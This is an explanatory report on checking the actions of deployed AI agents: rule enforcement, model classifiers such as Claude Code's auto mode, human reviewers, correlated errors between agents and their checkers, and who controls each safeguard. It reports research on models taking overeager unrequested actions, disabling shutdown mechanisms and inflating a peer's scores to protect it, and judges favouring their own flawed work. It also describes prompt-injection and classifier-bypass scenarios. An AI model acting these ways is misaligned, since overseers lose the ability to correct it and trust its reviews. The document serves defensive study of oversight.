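In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a written policy ordinary code can enforce. They used three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs: airline customer service (part of τ²-bench), a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, most often comparing a tool's arguments with stored data. For example, before canceling a ticket, the tool can confirm that it belongs to the customer asking.

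The medical benchmark had no policy of its own, so the researchers had language models write one. Code could enforce 60% of that policy, compared with 86% of the other two policies combined.

The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For instance, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could turn this into a rule by blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule would stop every unprompted offer, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble."

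Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the rules. The agents had the full policy in their instructions either way.

| Task | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without enforcement | Task success, without → with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
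| Medical records, with a user trying to cause a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured |

With enforcement, the violation rate was necessarily zero everywhere, because the code rejected every call that broke one of its rules and the researchers counted only violations of those rules. The car benchmark's own score is a better test, as it covers the whole policy and relies partly on a language model as judge. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

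The gains in task success were statistically significant for the car and medical tasks but not for the 50 airline tasks, so the safest reading is that the rules did not reduce task success. Newer models would probably break fewer rules without enforcement, as GPT-5 broke fewer than GPT-4o.

Rules cover much less of what people ask of a coding agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked at security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automatic classifier matched 16.6% of them to one of the product's built-in permission controls, and human labels suggested that this figure was too high. A control can block the command that saves code to a shared project, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the code contains. A team could write its own scanner for secrets, so the share of rules that could be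 enforced is higher than 16.6%. The support agent is easier to cover because it has only a few tools, and their arguments have clear meanings.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a good example of a model as checker because Anthropic has described both its design and its errors. Each action the agent proposes goes through up to four steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own settings allow, except that auto mode suspends settings broad enough to permit almost any code.
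2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers with a single token, yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.

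The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue persuasively that the user had already approved a deletion. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps out instructions planted in a web page or file. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them.

When the agent's explanations and results are hidden, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up that ID or made it up. But when Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic hid the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

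When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to a person.

### How often model checkers are wrong

Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | False stops in 10,000 real tool calls | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
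|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can overturn a block but can't add one, so it reduces false stops and increases misses. It cuts false stops from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. A model checking refunds could make the same mistake with a customer who writes "please sort this out."

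*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 37% of the agents' changes were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier stopped 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, about what random blocking would produce. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains far fewer such requests. Their benchmark also depends on the researchers' view of what a vague request authorizes.

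Anthropic has since changed the classifier in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the attacks that succeeded, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it, including on held-out attacks that Anthropic had no access to, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

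OpenAI's Auto-review reduces what its reviewer model has to check by running most of a coding agent's actions inside a sandbox and sending the model only requests to act outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In a typical 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in three.

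The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also approved 99.1% of requests that real users had approved, which suggests that it rarely blocks acceptable actions. However, users approve so many requests that their approval is a weak standard. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

A model checker's accuracy can depend heavily on how the agent's job is described to it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents to their intended tasks. With only a general description of the agent, the guard model let through 25% of the messages it should have blocked. With a refined list of permitted requests, it let through 4.7%, and its false-stop rate stayed just under 4%. With a list of forbidden requests, it let through 49%,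 because the list couldn't cover all the harmless-sounding requests that were outside the agent's job. The researchers based the test's labels on the same list of permitted requests, which favors that approach. Even so, a company with a support agent would probably do better to describe the requests it expects than to list every possible abuse.

### What people catch

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the permission requests.

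The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode's would have helped little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. The testers also got worse as a session went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran or commissioned the tester study, the March tests and Apollo's pilot. The tester study also favored the classifier in some ways. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed them, and nobody had told them to look for danger, while the classifier's instructions describe it at length. Anthropic published no false-stop rates for the study, so we can't tell how well the testers or the classifier separated dangerous commands from safe ones.

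Data from real use suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions where a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

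In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI agent. At each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored, and the experts chose that option 86% of the time. When they explained their decisions afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Agreeing with the agent wasn't an error, since both options were defensible, and the experiment doesn't measure how often experts would catch a dangerous command. But it suggests that expertise alone may not keep a reviewer independent.

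None of this evidence covers a manager who approves three large refunds a day with the order history on screen. Such a manager has more time, more information and more to lose than a tester reviewing a fiftieth request. Users seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

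The number of requests may therefore matter as much as who reviews them. Too many requests can also lead people to turn off the check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and almost half of the active users of its command-line version have written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. A company that wants its manager to read large refunds carefully should not send the manager $60 refunds to review.

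### From microseconds to seconds

Delays vary widely across several systems from 2026. *AgentWall* (2026) compares a local agent's actions with fixed rules. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) does the same but can also consult a model, and *Sapien* (2026) intercepts actions at a proxy. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a solver, a program that tests logical conditions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a model judge when checks that need less computation can't settle a case, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a model check the conversation before the agent changes any record.

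| Type of check | System | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | *Authenticated Workflows* | 0.03–0.4 milliseconds |
| Fixed rules | *AgentWall* | 0.2 milliseconds on average |
| Interception and logging at a proxy | *Sapien* | 15–45 milliseconds |
| Guard model tuned for speed | Pal and colleagues | 19–25 milliseconds (median) |
| General model as verifier | *Authenticated Workflows* | 150–500 milliseconds |
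| Logic solver | *VIGIL* | 270 milliseconds |
| Model judge | *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Model that checks the conversation | *PolicyGuard* | 7.9 seconds (median), or 2.6 with a smaller model |

The hardware, models and tasks differed between measurements, so only the large gaps mean much. The figure for Uber's guard also leaves out network delay. Zheng and colleagues put one turn of an agent's model at 2 to 10 seconds, so nobody would notice the added delay from a rule check or from the gateway that Shaw measured. A slow model judge, however, can double the length of every step. *PolicyGuard* added 13 to 45 seconds to the average customer service task, depending on the model. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of it, their test runs took 74% longer.

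Preparing the rules can take longer than applying them. *Sapien* needs less than a millisecond to apply a rule, but it has a model write a new policy for each task, which took 43 to 100 seconds on one benchmark. A company whose agent repeats the same task can avoid most of this delay by writing the policy once.

*SARC* (2026) argues that a check should never take as long as a model call, and that a model inside a check brings in the same unpredictability the check is meant to limit. It recommends turning the judgment into a rule or a small classifier beforehand. The objection about speed doesn't apply to Uber's guard, though the one about unpredictability does. The guard is fast because it outputs a single token and about 93% of its input is the same every time, so the server can reuse most of the computation.

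Where the model ran also affected Uber's choice. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't reliably answer within 100 milliseconds, partly because each request had to travel to another company's servers. Uber therefore ran open-weight models on its own machines. The fastest one took 81 milliseconds in an early test but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100%, though it let through 15% of adversarial requests in that test. Better serving software and hardware settings later reduced the delay to the figure in the table.

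### A session with 200 checked calls

A two-stage design such as auto mode's avoids most of the delay of a careful model. Suppose an agent makes 200 harmless calls that need a check, the fast filter takes 0.2 seconds, and the reasoning stage takes 3 seconds. These times are assumptions, but the filter's 8.5% false-stop rate comes from Anthropic's March results. The filter then sends 17 of the calls to the reasoning stage:

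200 × 0.2 + 17 × 3 = 40 + 51 = 91 seconds

Giving all 200 calls the slow check would take 600 seconds. *Agent-Sentry* measured a similar effect. It sends only 3.1% of decisions to its model judge, so the judge adds an average of 0.073 seconds per run instead of 2.4 seconds. Cunningham and colleagues used the same approach at the API to reduce the compute their classifiers need.

The filter alone would be even faster, at 40 seconds, but it would wrongly stop 17 actions. With both stages and a false-stop rate of 0.4%, the average is 0.8 per session. If false stops are independent, the chance of at least one is

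1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup> ≈ 55%

So a rate of false stops that sounds negligible would affect more than half of such sessions. In auto mode, the agent usually responds to a false stop by trying another approach, which adds one extra attempt. If each false stop ended the session instead, nobody could rely on the agent for long tasks.

Real sessions may contain fewer checked calls. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Even if all those blocks were mistakes, a 0.4% false-stop rate would mean only about 26 checked calls per session.

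Skipping or weakening the check on low-risk calls saves time, but Surapani and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the gaps left by exempting minor actions, reusing old decisions or checking calls in batches. The file edits that bypassed auto mode's classifier in the test by Ji and colleagues show that an agent can also avoid a check without any attacker involved. The method for choosing which calls get a weaker check or none therefore needs as much testing as the check itself.

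### Checking before or reviewing afterward

Review after the fact adds no delay, but it works only if the company can undo the action. Suppose the support agent adds 1,000 notes to tickets and 1% of them are wrong. If each correction takes two minutes, fixing them all takes 20 minutes. Having a person check every note in advance, at ten seconds each, would take almost three hours. But the company can't undo sending an email that contains the customer list, so reviewing it afterward would be too late.

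| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an internal note to a ticket | Yes | Review a sample afterward |
| Ordering a replacement lamp | Until it ships | Check before shipping |
| Issuing a $60 refund | Sometimes, with effort | Apply the limit first, look for patterns later |
| Emailing a customer | No | Check before sending |

Later review can also be more accurate, because the reviewer knows what happened next and can compare many sessions. For example, a refund for a broken lamp looks normal until the reviewer sees that the same address received 30 refunds in a month.

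*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produced. So a company will usually have to review a sample, or have a model choose which records a person reads. Reviewing a random 5% of an agent's notes will show how common errors are but leave most of them uncorrected. That is acceptable when the error is awkward wording, but not when it is a wrong delivery address.

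A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files without a check because version control keeps the old copy, but another program may act on the new version before anyone reviews it. If that program deletes a server, restoring the file won't bring the server back. Kairos avoids this by holding such edits back. A company without such a system can get some of this protection by requiring a check before any other program uses the edited files.

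## Can the checker fail together with the model it checks?

A second check adds protection only when it catches harmful actions that the first one missed. Suppose a customer complains that a lamp arrived in a slightly different shade of white from the one in the photo. The AI support agent treats this as damage and requests a $60 refund, which the company's policy doesn't allow. A second model reviewing the request reads the same email, makes the same mistake and approves the refund.

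A checker can fail together with the model it checks because the two share a blind spot. It can also fail because something it reads persuades or hijacks it, as when text planted in an email influences both the agent and the checker. Only the third kind of failure, collusion, requires the checker to act against the people it serves. In collusion, the checker detects the harmful action and works with the agent by letting it through.

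### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and either one can block an action. An action then gets through only if both miss it:

share missed by both = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if they miss cases independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

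If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, and the second check catches 90% of the first one's misses. If the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.5, then 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, get past both, and the second check catches only 45% of the first one's misses.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for checks with different miss rates:

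*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *r* · √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) · *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

The company can therefore improve a pair of checks by making either check more accurate or by making their mistakes less alike. A change that improves accuracy can make the mistakes more alike, and a change that makes them less alike can reduce accuracy.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

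Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the answer that most of the versions give. The usual reliability estimates for this method assumed that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested version.

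Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates doesn't explain them. People who work separately may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem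 are harder than others.

A majority vote of all 27 programs would still have been right on every test, because no more than eight of them failed on the same one. The experiment covered one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that programs would fail together at the same rate elsewhere.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

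Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often on both leaderboards. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. Choosing two of the best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. They differ from *r*, which measures how often two models are wrong on the same questions. Both measures matter for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, because it would still raise an alarm if the two wrong answers differed.

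Results from 2026 show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a large group fails together. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of these failures.

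Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91% of the time, so agreement was useful evidence but far from proof. Many items were ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

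Shared mistakes also distort how models judge one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured the similarity between models separately, by how much two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Controlling for the judged model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a larger Llama model, although the Llama model answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

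This is strong evidence that models share blind spots on questions with known answers, but weaker evidence about a refund reviewer. The company would have to measure that reviewer's *r* on refunds.

### When a model reviews its own work

A company might use the same model as both agent and reviewer for convenience. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favor their own outputs when judging them. They used requirements that ordinary code can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a test. When an output failed a requirement, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge had produced it than if an unrelated model had.

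The size of the bias varied by model and task. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own failures, even though 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. On instruction-following tests, Claude showed no such bias, and GPT-5's could have been due to chance. The programming result may occur because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code misunderstands it again when reviewing the code.

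Judges also favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older families of open-weight models and found that judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same models.

Where an action appears in the conversation also affects how a model rates it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to the model's own output. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection than they were in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself.

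The support agent's company should therefore send a proposed refund to a reviewer in a new conversation instead of asking the agent to check itself. It should also test the reviewer on the real agent's actions. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was weak or absent when models rated work from other sources, so a test on a fixed set of examples can make self-review look more reliable than it is.

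### A checker that reads the attacker's text

Cases fall into a blind spot by chance, but an attacker can choose what the checker reads. If the agent and the checker both receive a stranger's email, the same passage can mislead both. A value of *r* measured on ordinary mistakes may therefore be far too low for attacks.

Judges can be swayed without an explicit instruction. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested them with cues such as an appeal to authority, a claim that most people prefer one answer, or a statement of what the user wants to hear. Accuracy on factual questions ranged from 50.5% for one model facing appeals to authority to 97% for another facing distracting text. No model reached 91% on every kind of cue. Adding a second model from the same family as an auditor recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When the auditor came from another family, which one worked best depended on the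 cue.

One remedy is to give the checker less text that somebody else controls, as Claude Code's auto mode already does. The refund reviewer could receive the order, the price, the amount and earlier refunds, but not the agent's argument for paying.

The customer's email is harder to withhold, because only the email describes the fault. The company could have customers choose the fault from a list, so the reviewer would see the claim but no free text. This would block planted instructions, but a dishonest customer could still select "broken".

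### Collusion and the two-person rule

Businesses have long had to plan for employees who might steal together. Their main defense is separation of duty, which divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that Clark and Wilson, in their 1987 comparison of commercial and military security, considered this important for keeping business records accurate.

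The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* justifies separation of duties on the grounds that two authorized people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. NIST's version, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, also separates the people who manage access from those who manage audits. Under a two-person rule, two people must approve a sensitive command. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating those people to reduce the risk of collusion.

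Suppose 1% of employees would approve a fraudulent payment. If the company pairs employees at random, both members would approve it in about 0.01% of pairs. A dishonest employee also has to find out whether a colleague is willing, and an honest colleague may report the attempt.

Two copies of one model have the same parameters, so a harmful tendency in one is probably in the other. If *r* is close to 1, the 1% risk stays near 1%, and rotating the copies doesn't lower it. Separate credentials still help, because a reviewer that can't issue refunds can't steal money by itself. But the company should not count the copies as two independent parties.

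Evidence that models might protect one another comes from simulations. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being told to, in some cases by disabling the shutdown mechanism. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that inflated a peer's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, the kind of failure that matters most for a checker.

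A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models, though some rates differed considerably. In tests of four models, it also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much, so the behavior doesn't seem to be a special loyalty to other AI systems, but the scores were still wrong.

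In these simulations, the checker had information about its past work with the peer, and in the scoring tasks a low score would lead to the peer's shutdown. A refund reviewer needs neither kind of information. Leniency doesn't prove collusion, since the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured has similar effects without any plan to deceive. Proposals known as AI control call for planning as if the model might work against its overseers, and for relying on checks outside it.

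### Which placements share the agent's faults

Moving a model-based check to another layer doesn't by itself make its mistakes independent. If the company runs the same reviewer at the gateway instead of in the harness, the reviewer is harder for an attacker to disable, but it still misreads the same emails.

| Check | Can it make the agent's mistakes? | Can an email persuade it? | Could it collude? |
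|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own trained refusals | Yes, because the same model acts and refuses | Yes | There is no second party |
| Model at the API, gateway, harness or tool | Yes, especially if it is the same model | Yes, if it reads the email | Possibly |
| Fixed limit in the payments service | Only if its author made the same mistake | No | No |
| Human reviewer | Yes, on some cases | Yes | Possibly, with other people |

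Reading a model's internal states doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 15 open-weight models and compared pairs of probes on the same claims. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as the models'. Anthropic's success in combining a probe with a text classifier is consistent with this result, since those are two different kinds of checker.

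The $200 limit doesn't depend on what an email says, but it can still be wrong in the same way as the agent. If a language model turns the company's written policy into code, that model may misread the same ambiguous sentence as the agent. Someone should therefore test the rule against examples that a person has worked out separately.

### Choosing the second checker

Switching to another model family usually reduces correlation, but perhaps not by much. In Chen's tests of a group of 15 models on mixed questions, the average correlation was 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

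A checker chosen for its independence may be weaker and miss more. Suppose the current reviewers each miss 10% of bad refunds and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, so about 4.2% of bad refunds get past both. Replacing one reviewer with a model from another family that also misses 10%, but with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. But if the replacement misses more than about 15% at that correlation, the new pair misses more than the old one. Pombal and colleagues found that a mixed panel reduced self-preference mainly because it included good judges, and less because its members came from different families.

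A much weaker checker can be worthwhile if its errors are independent. One that misses half of all bad refunds would reduce a 10% miss rate to 5%, slightly better than the 5.5% from a second checker that also misses 10% but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. The errors of fixed rules can be nearly independent for the harms they cover, because the rules work so differently from a model.

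In a majority vote, weak checkers can outvote a good one. On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2%. In the test on Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If instead any single checker can block a refund, adding a weak one can't increase the number of bad refunds that get through, though it can increase the number of good refunds that get blocked.

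Human reviewers also make mistakes, but their mistakes may be less alike than those of models. By Kohli's measure, human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same datasets. The comparison somewhat favors people, because human annotators also determined which answers counted as correct.

People are especially useful for examining cases that both models approved, since no disagreement flags those cases for review. But a small random sample may reveal little. Suppose the agent requests 10,000 refunds, 100 of them improper, and 5.5% of the improper ones get past both checks. That is five or six refunds, and a person who reads a random 5% of the approved refunds will probably find none of them.

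Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask both models whether a refund qualifies and, separately, whether it fails to qualify. If both models answer yes to both questions, each has contradicted itself, and a person should review the case. In the researchers' tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the errors two models shared. The method can't find a shared error when neither model contradicts itself.

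To estimate *r*, staff can submit 200 test requests that they know are improper, with no real money attached. If each check misses 10% and the misses are independent, about two requests will get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, about 11 will. Staff can include only the kinds of mistakes they have thought of, so they should add a new kind whenever a random review or a complaint reveals one.

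## Who controls each place, and how do deployed systems divide the work?

A company can add a second checker only in the parts of the stack it controls. The company behind the support agent can write a new gateway rule in an afternoon, but it can't retrain a model it rents or change the code of another firm's payment service.

Control usually falls to four parties. The developer trains the model, and the host runs it and serves it through an API. The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, chooses the harness, the gateway's rules and the agent's credentials. The service owner runs the database, mail system or payment system that carries out tool calls. One firm can have several of these roles. Anthropic both trains and hosts Claude, while Amazon's Bedrock also hosts other companies' models. A company with its own order database is both deployer and service owner, though it may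 split the work between two teams.

One party's change can create a risk for another. Surapani and colleagues point out that when the owner of a tool server changes a tool's behavior or description, an agent may be able to do more than before, even though the deployer has released no new code. They recommend that the deployer reapprove the agent's permissions after such a change.

### Who could have stopped the email?

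Suppose a stranger opens a ticket, the agent follows the instruction hidden in the planted email, and its reply to the stranger contains the whole customer list.

| Party | What it could have done | What its own records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model to ignore the planted request | Nothing, unless it also hosts the model or somebody reports the case |
| Host | Flagged the planted text or the outgoing list | The email, the list and the reply, for as long as it keeps them |
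| Deployer | Refused the bulk query at the gateway, or issued a separate token for each ticket | The email and every tool call, if the harness and gateway log them |
| Owner of the order database | Refused any record outside the ticket | A large query under the agent's valid credential |
| Owner of the mail service | Little, unless it scans messages for bulk data | An ordinary reply to the person who wrote in |

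The host and the deployer might both hold a complete record of the theft that nobody reads. The database owner has only a query from an approved agent. Surapani and colleagues call it an "attribution gap" when a call carries a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task a person authorized. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls without a credential, because the credential makes them look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. They also warn that such surveys may reflect commercial interests.

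The company could narrow the gap by attaching the ticket number to every call. The database log would then show when the agent read thousands of customers' records under one ticket, and the company could easily set an alarm for that. The company also has to keep the logs long enough to investigate a leak and store them where the agent can't edit them. If the host deletes conversations after 30 days and the company discovers the leak after 60, the company can find out why the agent ran the query only from its own copy of the email.

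### When no API is obligatory

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without a provider API, so a deployment may have no outside host. The remaining protections are then the model's training, the deployer's own controls, and the services the agent acts on.

An honest company can manage this loss. If the lamp seller ran its support agent on an open-weight model, it could put a classifier at its own gateway and train an activation probe, since the activations would be on its own machines. But it would have to maintain these checks itself, and no outside host would add a new classifier after someone discovered a jailbreak.

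If the deployer is the attacker, only the outside services offer dependable protection. An attacker has no reason to restrict the harness and can train the model's refusals away. But the agent still has to get past the victim's login pages, network rules and access checks, which work without the attacker's cooperation.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described this problem in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), posted on November 24. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed the rise since September. Attackers were combining "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security teams originally built to test their own defenses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

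Resold access differs from open models because the requests still go through a host's API, where any classifier can check them. But the host sees the reseller's account, or a stolen one, instead of the person behind the attack. This makes identity checks much less useful, and when the host closes the account, the attacker can buy access through another.

Strict checks at an API also give less protection when open models are nearly as good as the models behind it. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. In that evaluation, Kimi was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Checks at a leading developer's API can still keep attackers from using the strongest models, but attackers may not need those models for many tasks.

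The host's records have the same limit. Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understate what they do.

The NCSC's findings about the services under attack are more encouraging. According to Martin, the agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. Automation made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which leaves less time to fix a known flaw. But a database that requires a valid key will reject every request without one, however many times an attacker tries.

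### What EU law asks of each party

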